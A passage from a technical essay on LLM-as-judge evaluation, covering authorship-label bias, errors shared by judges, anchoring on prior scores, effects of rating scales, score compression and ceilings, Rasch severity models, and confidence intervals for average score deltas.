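This matters for self-evaluation, where the conversation often shows that the compared model wrote the answer, while the judge's prompt may attribute it to another model. If Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own work and GPT-5.5 was the judge, labels like these could add about 0.6 points to the average delta (0.28 + 0.34). An evaluator might conclude that Claude is overconfident, even if both models would give the work the same score without labels.

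Whether the "own" label raises or lowers a score depends on the criterion. In a second test, the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10. The label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Giving both models the same neutral description of the author would remove the difference between the labels, but the judges could still recognise a model's style.

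### Mistakes that judges share

Unlike favouritism, a mistake that the judge and the compared model share leaves no trace in the deltas. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied such mistakes on nine sets of human-scored material, which they call panels. They compared three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Because Jev works so differently, it might be expected to make different mistakes.

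On all seven panels that used ordered rating levels, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The table gives the average weighted kappa.

| Material | Between judges | Between judges and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single turns in a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| AI assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 |
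| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Replies in conversations about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Replies in conversations with a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 |

This pattern could come from noisy human labels or from all the judges tending to score low. On six of the seven panels, all four judges gave lower average scores than people did. People put 36.3% of their essay ratings in the top two levels, while no judge put more than 4.2% there. The people may have followed conventions that the judges' rubric didn't state.

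Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ran a more specific test on Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels, 84 in all. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these items (96.0%). To estimate how many would match by chance, the researchers counted how often each language model gave that same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. This estimate, which allows for a shared tendency to score low, was only 50.3%.

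The result hardly changed with more reasoning or with more expensive models from the same three companies. For a second classifier-like model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. The Decider's training data include some labels from a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna, which might explain part of its overlap. Jev's developer has not disclosed what Jev was trained on.

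The human labels are not fully reliable. Six of the panels had several human raters, and 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on those panels were on items the raters disagreed about. For some of those items, the judges' shared answer may have been as reasonable as the label. The raters were unanimous on the other ten, so disagreement can't explain those errors.

If an evaluator had used Jev as the judge, the language models would have had a delta of 0 on all 242 repeated errors. A delta is the model's error minus the judge's, so a shared error cancels out on every item, and the mean absolute difference and the limits of agreement can't reveal it either. Suppose the shared errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and each rater's separate errors have one of 0.5. Each rater's total error then has a standard deviation of about 2.1, but the standard deviation of the deltas is only 0.7, so two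 inaccurate raters would seem to confirm each other.

Using only the judge's most confident scores doesn't solve the problem, because the language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident. Rao and Callison-Burch tried a panel of judges, but its median rating was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's.

### When self-reports match the judge but not people

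If a model's self-evaluation and a judge's evaluation of it have a common source, their agreement may be weak evidence of how people see the model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared models' self-evaluations with evaluations by judges and by people.

Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered 300 questionnaire items about their own behaviour, such as whether they tend to add disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. A factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, found five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the task and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests), boldness, and verbosity. The self-reports were consistent, with a reliability of at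 least 0.93 out of 1 for every trait.

To see how the models actually behaved, the study ran 20 everyday prompts five times on each model, producing 2,500 responses. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the responses on the five traits, but each skipped those from its own developer's models. The study also had 151 people rate a sample of 300 responses. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

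| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

On most traits, models' self-reports matched neither people's ratings nor LLM judges' ratings. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded. An LLM judge would detect such failures about as well as people would.

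Responsiveness is the exception. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Someone who checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would conclude that it worked fairly well for this trait. Checking whether the three judges agreed would not have exposed the problem.

Noise in the human ratings would lower their correlation with everything else, but it doesn't seem to explain the result, because the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was still only 0.26 after a correction for unreliable measurement. The length, formatting and enthusiasm of the responses don't explain it either. With those held constant, the correlation between self-reports and judge scores rose to 0.67.

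The evidence that self-reports and the judge share something that people don't is still weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was significant (p = 0.04), but this was one uncorrected test on 25 models, some of them closely related. The study also tested whether a single common factor could explain all three sets of scores. If it could, the correlation between self-reports and people's scores should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.3. The observed 0.18 is lower, but within the margin of error. The study calls the pattern suggestive, not established.

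The questionnaire asked about general habits, while self-evaluation usually means scoring a particular answer. Correlations across models also don't show whether a model's scores are too high. But if post-training gives models a shared idea of what a good assistant is, that idea could influence both a model's scores for its own answers and the judge's scores for them. The effect would then cancel out of the deltas, like any other shared error. An average delta near zero on a quality such as helpfulness would not show that people would agree with either score.

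### Scores that the judge has already seen

A judge's prompt sometimes includes earlier scores, for example when a system sends revised work back for another evaluation. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior scores were random numbers between 0 and 3.99, so they contained no information about the text.

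Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower with the note. The average fall was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but under 0.1 for three models. With a pass mark of 4, the note cut Claude's pass rate by 22 percentage points.

If such a note is shown only to the judge, the average delta rises by the amount that the judge's scores fall. If it is shown to both models, the average delta stays the same only if their scores fall equally. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge and GPT-4.1 as the compared model, the average delta would still rise by about 0.3.

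Since all the prior scores were low, this experiment can't show whether high ones would raise the judge's scores. The number itself may not have been the main cause. On one piece of creative writing, including a prior score lowered GPT-4.1's mean score from 5.00 to 4.36, and whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. Calling the text a revision, without giving a score, lowered the mean to 4.80.

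A second experiment gives better evidence that judges move towards a particular earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 classified 219 commercial messages for which people had supplied the correct labels. When its prompt presented a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier verdict, its agreement with that label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Showing one model the other's scores could likewise bring the deltas closer to zero while making the scores less accurate.

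A warning to ignore the earlier verdict prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages, but it didn't help on the one numerical task that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. On that task, the note lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is safer than asking the judge to ignore them.

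### Other models' answers as context

Opinions that don't include scores can also change a judge's rating. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), a model answered a question, saw six responses under people's names, and answered again. The six responses were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges rated the revised answer from 1 to 5, once without the six responses and once with them.

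On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B gave the same answer a higher rating when shown six correct responses and a lower rating when shown six wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B barely changed. Removing judges' ratings of their own family's answers did not change the direction of the effect for any judge, so family preference can't explain the result.

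If Mistral were the judge and Gemma the compared model, the average delta would fall when both were shown correct responses and rise when both were shown wrong ones. With a balanced mix of responses, the two effects could cancel out in the average and only increase the scatter between items.

The discussion can change the model's answer as well as the rating. On TruthfulQA, a classifier estimated the probability that a revised answer supported the wrong claim. The average was 14.2% when the model saw no other responses and 32.6% after it saw six wrong ones. If the model then scores its revised answer with the discussion still in its prompt, while the judge sees only the answer, part of the delta may come from that difference in context.

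Hiding the discussion from both models makes their scores more comparable but not necessarily accurate. Even without the discussion, the four open-weight judges agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235. They gave an average score of 3.91 to answers known to be correct and 2.32 to answers known to be wrong. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap roughly doubled, from 1.59 points to 3.30.

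## Rating scales, and averaging across targets and dimensions

Suppose a judge sees the correct answers and a compared model doesn't, and each gives the average score that judges gave under the same condition in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues. The compared model then looks severe on right answers, with an average delta of −0.99, and lenient on wrong ones, with +0.72. Its overall average delta depends on the proportion of right and wrong answers the evaluator included.

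Anyone who averages deltas across cells assumes that one point means about the same in each cell. How well that assumption holds depends on the scale, how widely each rater spreads its scores, and how close the scores are to the ends of the scale.

### Unequal steps

Ratings are ordinal. A 7 is better than a 6, but the step from 6 to 7 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. For this reason, Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, calls the difference between two ordinal outcomes "not well defined". In the rubric from the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, the step from 5 to 6 marks the point where a state affects a concrete choice, but the rubric doesn't define the step from 3 to 4.

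The average delta can change with the numbers assigned to the labels, even if the labels stay in the same order. Suppose a judge rates one answer "fair" and another "good", and a compared model rates them "poor" and "excellent". If the four labels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, each rater's scores add up to 5 and the average delta is 0. Changing "poor" to 0 makes the average delta −0.5, and changing "excellent" to 5 instead makes it +0.5.

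The coding can't reverse the sign of the average delta if, at every level of the scale, the model places at least as many items at or above that level as the judge does. The model's mean is then at least as high as the judge's under any coding that preserves the order of the levels. An evaluator can check this condition by comparing the two raters' score counts.

### Changing only the numbers

Even a single model can score the same answers inconsistently when the numeric scale changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers by the same criteria on 13 numeric scales, then converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100. The table shows the mean scores for six of the scales on three benchmarks: MATH-500 (mathematics problems), Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and IFEval (requests with explicit constraints).

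| Scale | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | 83.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 82.5 |
| −5 to 2 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 82.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 77.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 77.6 |

On Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini would have an average delta of −4.1 points against itself if it scored from 0 to 5 as the judge and from 0 to 10 as the compared model. Individual scores moved more than the means did. Across the 12 other scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% by more than 20. Scores were more sensitive to the scale on tasks that call for judgement, where 19.9% differed by more than 10 points, than on tasks with checkable answers, where 11.8% did.

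These percentages include ordinary variation between runs, which probably explains some of the movement. For the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, the share on Arena-Hard was 28.8% in one of the study's analyses and 13.8% in another. The largest effects came from scales with unusual upper limits. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 16.0% on a scale from 6 to 7. A judge that treats 7 as the top mark would produce such a shift, because a 7 on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale converts to only 80 out of 100.

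Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, separated the effect of a scale's numbers from ordinary variation between runs. They kept the descriptions of the levels but reversed their numbers, so that on a five-point scale 1 meant excellent. A judge that follows the descriptions would then give a 2 where it had given a 4, and subtracting the new score from 6 would recover the original. Seven judges scored five benchmarks, twice with the normal numbers and once with the reversed ones. In 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, exact agreement between the normal scores and the converted reversed scores was more than 2 percentage points lower than agreement between the two normal runs.

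On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores in a second normal run, but only 80.8% when the rating scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 repeated fewer scores between normal runs, 86.2%, but reversing the scale lowered that much less, to 81.9%. These figures measure how often scores changed, not whether they rose or fell, so an average delta could be larger or smaller than they suggest.

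The researchers propose scoring on both the normal and reversed scales and averaging the results. This works perfectly if the judge always writes a number that is too high by the same amount, h. When its answer would otherwise be t, it writes t + h on the normal scale and 6 − t + h on the reversed scale. The reversed score converts to t − h, so the average is t. Real judges' errors may not be this consistent, but in the study averaging made the scores less dependent on the scale's direction without reducing their agreement with people.

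The best choice of scale is less certain. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. Average human and model scores agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale and least closely on the 0–10 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the number of available levels doesn't explain the result. But the human scores could also change with the scale, the best scale differed between benchmarks, and each benchmark supplied only 25 items. When comparing models, using the same scale for all of them matters more than finding the best scale.

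### Compression towards the middle

Two raters can use the same scale and still spread their scores differently. Suppose that a compared model's scores lie half as far from 5 as the judge's:

model's score = 5 + 0.5 × (judge's score − 5)

delta = −0.5 × (judge's score − 5)

| Target | Judge's score | Model's score | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Middling | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Strong | 7 | 6 | −1 |

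With equal numbers of answers from the three targets, the average delta is 0. With three answers from the weak target for every one from the strong target, and none from the middling one, it is +0.5. With those proportions reversed, it is −0.5. In general, the average delta here is (5 − the judge's mean score) / 2, so it varies with the quality of the answers even though the model's scoring habits stay the same.

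The model seems to favour the weak target over the strong one by two points, but it would treat any other target with the same scores the same way. Its scores have a correlation of 1 with the judge's. Doubling each score's distance from 5 would make them match the judge's, but adding a constant to every score would not. The deltas don't show whether the model understates the differences between targets or the judge exaggerates them.

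In the extreme case, a rater gives every item the same score. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares LLM judges with workers' own ratings, tested a constant prediction based on the workers' mean, without using any judge. It matched their average rating almost exactly. When the researchers corrected judge scores to the right mean, the scores still failed to reproduce the share of ratings above an acceptance threshold. A model that hardly distinguishes between items can therefore have an average delta of zero.

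*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found compression in a medical task where the extremes matter most. Clinicians sometimes ask a patient to draw a clock that shows ten past eleven, and score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 597 of these drawings, about 100 at each level that people had assigned. The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to drawings that people had scored 5. The pattern persisted when GPT-5 saw 30 scored examples, five per level, and when the prompt contained no clinical terms.

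Any imperfect rater would show some of this pattern, because a wrong score can only be too high when the correct score is 0 and too low when it is 5. How often each score occurred is better evidence. The language models gave too few 0s and 5s overall, while the best image models trained on such drawings used each score about as often as people did.

The problem was largely hidden in aggregate measures. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, compared with 91% for the best trained image model. Because the sample had equal numbers of drawings at each accuracy level, errors at the two ends of the scale also tend to cancel in an average delta. They would not cancel in a sample of mostly accurate drawings, and the same models would look more severe.

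A human score of 3 or less counted as possible cognitive impairment. Of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 also gave 81% a 4 or 5, compared with 45% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Gemini. Compressing the scale by changing 5s to 4s would not affect these percentages, so GPT-5.4 and Gemini must also have marked many good drawings down to 3 or lower.

Language models compressed scores on only two of the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli checked. When Sunkavalli compared one human rater with the other on those two sets, the trend was the opposite, so noise in the human scores doesn't explain the compression.

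*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares an LLM judge's scores with one person's on 20 pairs of decompiled programs, each with a raw version and one improved by a language model. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the judge spread its scores more widely, and its gap between raw and improved code was 2.8 times the person's. Almost all of the disagreement was about the raw code. With only one human rater, the study can't establish which gap is right, but it shows that similar rankings can come with very different effect sizes.

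### Floors, ceilings and false favouritism

If a judge gives an answer 9 out of 10, no compared model can have a delta above +1 on it. Suppose a model scores every answer two points higher than the judge does, up to the maximum of 10. It gives a 7 to a target the judge scores at 5, and a 10 to one the judge scores at 9. The deltas are +2 and +1, so the model appears to favour the first target by a point, but only because the scale stops at 10.

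Subtracting one delta from the other gives what statisticians call a difference in differences:

(model's score for X − model's score for Y) − (judge's score for X − judge's score for Y)

This removes a constant offset between the two raters, so it is a natural test for favouritism. But the offset has to be the same number of points for both targets, which is often impossible on a bounded scale. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (2025), a review of such methods, calls their use on limited outcomes problematic. It recommends models built for the type of outcome, such as logit models for yes-or-no results and fractions.

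*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on papers that had received both human and LLM-assisted peer reviews. LLM-assisted reviews rated LLM-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers 0.244 points higher. The difference of 0.096 was weak evidence of favouritism (p = 0.058). Even a clear result would have needed a check on how the reviews used the scale, because if LLM-assisted reviews use a narrower range of ratings and LLM-assisted papers are weaker on average, a gap like this appears without any favouritism.

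*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested the risk with simulated judges, some of which compressed or stretched scores by a fifth. Under several kinds of judge bias, tests on the uncorrected scores produced far too many false positives.

A floor can also hide or reverse a real effect, as happened in *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users' one-sided emotional attachment to them. Its pre-registered tests compare test and control conversations. A score of 0 means the chatbot maintained appropriate boundaries. The researchers ran the tests with one judge, then repeated them with a second.

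| | Judge A | Judge B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, all turns | 0.600 | 1.259 | +0.659 |
| Mean score, control conversations | 0.289 | 1.207 | +0.918 |
| Effects below zero | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 | |

Judge B rarely gave a 0, so it rated as neutral many responses that judge A had scored 0. This raised the control scores more than the test scores, which shrank the measured effects. The effects changed most for the two Claude models, which had the lowest control scores. With judge B, both appeared to behave better in the test conversations than in the control conversations on all three dimensions. Still, the two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The researchers therefore present the ranking as their main finding and treat the effect sizes as specific to judge A.

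The simplest check is to count how many of each rater's scores in each cell lie at the ends of the scale. A Tobit model treats a top score as "at least this high" and estimates what the effect would be without the limit. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied one to people's survey ratings. On one item, the share of people at the maximum rose from 3.8% to 10.7%, but allowing for the ceiling raised the estimated effect only from 0.49 to 0.53 standard deviations. A ceiling also may not fully explain an effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that scores dropped after a low prior score, and the drop still averaged 0.23 points when the original scores were not near the top.

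### Averaging over dimensions and targets

If a model's average delta is +2 on honesty and −2 on relevance, its average over both dimensions is 0, the same as for a model that agrees with the judge on everything. Deltas can also cancel because the scales run in different directions. On some dimensions, such as Petri's "concerning", a higher score is worse, so an evaluator who wants an overall measure of leniency first has to reverse the signs of those deltas.

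Dimensions may also have different ranges. In the study of proactive assistants by Oh and colleagues, Gemini's average delta was +0.170 for correct work, on a scale from 0 to 1, and −0.134 for trust, on a scale from 1 to 5. The plain average of the two is +0.018, which suggests near agreement. As percentages of their ranges, the deltas are +17.0% and −3.4%, which average +6.8%. Converting to a common range is better than mixing units, but equal percentages may still not represent equal differences in quality.

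The total also depends on the weights. Suppose a model has an average delta of +1 on 20 answers from one target and −0.5 on 80 answers from another. Weighting each cell equally gives +0.25, and weighting each answer equally gives (20 − 40)/100, or −0.2, so the model looks lenient under one weighting and severe under the other. Weighting answers equally describes the set that the evaluator collected, while weighting cells equally describes how the model treats an average target. Either can be reasonable, but the weights should be the same for every compared model. If a judge or model refuses to score some answers, weighting by answer unintentionally changes the balance between cells.

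Four models can have a total of zero for quite different reasons:

| | Target X, honesty | Target X, relevance | Target Y, honesty | Target Y, relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Model C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Model D | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Model B differs from the judge by dimension and model C by target. Model D's differences are harder to detect because they average zero for each target and for each dimension. They are visible only in the individual cells, where D scores X's honesty and Y's relevance higher than the judge does. If each cell also includes the number of items and the judge's mean, readers can see whether the positive deltas belong to the low-scoring targets, as they would under compression.

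Sunkavalli's results for the English essays show the same thing in real data. The table gives the average difference between each LLM judge's scores and the mean score from two trained human raters, as a percentage of the scale's range.

| Judge | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 7 | Set 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | −9.3 | −4.4 | −27.8 | −5.0 | −11.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | −23.4 | −8.0 | −31.6 | −1.1 | −16.0 |
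| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −23.8 | −13.4 | −35.8 | −14.0 | −21.7 |
| Nova Lite | −26.2 | −21.2 | −30.6 | −9.5 | −21.9 |

Nova Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same mean, but Nova Lite was about 8 points more severe on set 2 and about 5 points less severe on set 7. All four judges were far more severe than people on set 7 and much closer to them on set 8. By comparison, the two trained raters differed from each other by at most 1% of the range on any set.

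On the Portuguese ENEM essays, constant differences between the twelve judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, and judges differing over particular essays or essay topics accounted for another 15.3%. An average delta therefore captures only about half of the lasting differences between these judges.

### Estimating severity with a Rasch model

Educational researchers have long had to compare examiners who mark different candidates on different questions. Many use a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the examiners' severity, the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to language models that rated hate speech. With d for the difficulty of a question, the model is

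log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − d − α − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of score k against score k − 1, meaning the probability of k divided by the probability of k − 1. It has no upper or lower limit, and its unit is the logit. Even odds are 0 logits, and odds of about 2.7 to 1 are 1 logit.

The right side breaks that number into four parts. θ is the level of the thing rated, here how hateful a comment is. The difficulty d is higher for questions that only extreme comments satisfy, such as whether a comment calls for genocide. α is the rater's severity, so a higher α makes a high score less likely. The threshold τₖ is how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k.

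A pass/fail scale shows how the model represents a ceiling. Let d and τ be zero, and let two raters have severities of 0 and 1.

| Answer | Chance of a pass, severity 0 | Chance of a pass, severity 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| θ = 4 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

The raters are one logit apart on both answers, but their average delta in points is much smaller on the better answer because both pass it nearly every time. Comparing the deltas in points would make it look as if the second rater had treated the two answers differently.

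Software fits the model by searching for the values that best account for all the scores together. Not every rater has to score every item, as long as enough shared items connect the raters. Like the average delta, the model can't determine a true zero for severity, so the zero has to come from a convention or from human scores.

It also assumes that each rater's severity is constant. An LLM judge that is lenient with weak answers and severe with strong ones breaks this assumption, because no single α can describe its severity. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as evidence of a problem with the raters, the questions or the scale, and they investigate it instead of adding terms until the equation fits.

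Sachdeva and Boudol used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from general sentiment to calls for violence. Nine language models answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. The researchers fitted one scale to the people's ratings and another to the models'. The two scales ordered the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much higher on the models' scale than on the people's, so a comment had to be more extreme before the models gave it high ratings on those questions.

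Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should be harder than moving from a lower answer to "agree". On the three most extreme questions, the models' thresholds were out of order. When thresholds are out of order, at least one middle answer is never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness, and a one-point delta on that question has no consistent meaning. The models still agreed well with one another on violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), so checking agreement alone would have missed the problem.

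When the researchers placed 33 models on the scale used for human raters, models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe (r = 0.52), meaning they were less likely to identify features of hate speech in a comment. The correlation doesn't show whether the stricter threshold is more accurate.

Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model to the ENEM essay scores, with the human scores as the zero point. Severity ranged from −0.38 logits for Llama 3.3 70B to +2.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ranking the judges by their average point difference from the human scores gave the same order, with about 80 points to each logit throughout the range. The Rasch model added little to the averages in this study, probably because every judge scored every essay and few mean scores were near the ends of the scale. It is more useful when raters score different items or when many scores are at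 the top or bottom of the scale.

### Leaderboards and halo

Sunkavalli had registered a test of whether severity distorts a leaderboard that ranked the twelve judges by their agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs changed places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029. Randomly shuffling the corrections gave a significance threshold of 0.107, so the test found no evidence that severity had distorted the ranking. It could not have detected reversals below that threshold, so severity may still have changed the order of judges with similar scores.

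Another registered test concerned halo, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence its scores on separate dimensions. Averaging over dimensions can easily hide halo. If a judge gives an answer 9 for honesty and 3 for relevance, a compared model that scores only by general impression might give it 6 for both. The deltas are −3 and +3, which average to 0.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to calculate each judge's expected score on each dimension, then checked whether departures from those scores were correlated across dimensions. The average correlation was 0.264 for the LLM judges and 0.148 for trained human raters. The difference of 0.116 just exceeded the required margin of 0.10. However, the LLM judges had scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the human raters had scored English essays on other traits.

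Sunkavalli then had the LLM judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the people.

| Essays | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On these essays, the typical judge showed less halo than either person, and no judge showed more halo than the higher of the two people in each set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that language models show more halo than trained people. The question remains open because this second comparison was not part of the registered plan and the measure depends on how it is calculated. For example, the same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the Rasch model to people alone.

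Scoring each dimension in a separate call reduced halo, whether or not people show more halo than LLM judges do. Among six cheaper judges, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. If the judge scores all the dimensions in one call and the compared model scores them separately, that difference in procedure will cause some of the deltas on individual dimensions.

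## The uncertainty of an average delta

Two cells can have different average deltas simply because each contains a limited number of items. If the items are a random sample from a larger set, such as all the questions users might ask, the standard error estimates how much the average would vary from one sample to another:

standard error = s / √n

Here, s is the standard deviation of the deltas and n is the number of items. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. With 50 items and s = 1.5, the standard error is 0.21, so the interval is the average delta ± 0.42. The limits of agreement for the same data would be the average delta ± 2.9, because they describe single items rather than the average.

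The interval assumes that the average is roughly normal and that the items are independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred items. The approximation is most likely to fail when most deltas are zero and a few large ones determine s.

### Items that come in groups

Suppose that the 50 items are five answers to each of ten prompts. If the judge misunderstands a prompt, it may misjudge all five answers, so deltas from the same prompt tend to be alike. With m answers per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

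design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The interval widens by a factor of √2.2, from ± 0.42 to ± 0.62, and the 50 answers give about as much precision as 23 independent ones. Collecting 50 answers to each of the same ten prompts would narrow the interval only to ± 0.52, while collecting one answer to each of 50 prompts would narrow it to ± 0.42.

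*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the correlations in the data instead of an assumed value. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using a model's accuracy on school math problems. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates rather than 100 templates raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Ordinary 95% intervals then contained the score for the full set of problems only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which works much like clustering, raised this to 85%. An evaluator with only ten prompts should therefore treat ± 0.62 as a minimum.

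### The gap between two models

Suppose that models A and B score the same 50 independent items and have average deltas of +1.0 and +0.5, and that each model's deltas have a standard deviation of 1.5. The gap between the averages could still be real even though their 95% intervals, +0.58 to +1.42 and +0.08 to +0.92, overlap. Both models' deltas contain the same judge scores, so those scores and their noise cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

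The evaluator should therefore subtract B's score from A's on each item and calculate the standard error from those differences. If the two sets of deltas have a correlation of 0.7, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2 × 0.3), or 1.16. The gap is then 0.5 ± 0.32, clearly above zero. Treating the two averages as independent would give 0.5 ± 0.59, which includes zero.

Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the overlap rule among common misreadings of confidence intervals. A gap is significant if the two 95% intervals don't overlap, but it can also be significant if they do.

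### Items, calls and wording

The standard error s/√n reflects the choice of items and the noise in a single call per item. It doesn't reflect the wording of the prompt, because every item shares it. With n items, w wordings and k calls per item and wording, the variance of the average delta is roughly

σ²(items) / n + σ²(calls) / (n × w × k) + σ²(wording) / w

The first term is the variation in deltas between items, the second is the run-to-run noise of the judge and the compared model together, and the third is how much the average delta shifts between equally reasonable wordings. The table assumes variances of 1.75, 0.5 and 0.09. The first two add up to 2.25, the square of 1.5.

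| Design | Interval for the wordings used | Interval for any reasonable wording |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items, one wording, one call | ± 0.42 | ± 0.72 |
| 50 items, one wording, five calls | ± 0.38 | ± 0.70 |
| 50 items, five wordings, one call each | ± 0.38 | ± 0.46 |
| 500 items, one wording, one call | ± 0.13 | ± 0.60 |

Using ten times as many items makes the first interval very narrow but hardly narrows the second. Repeating the same prompt doesn't help much either, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repetition can't measure the effect of wording.

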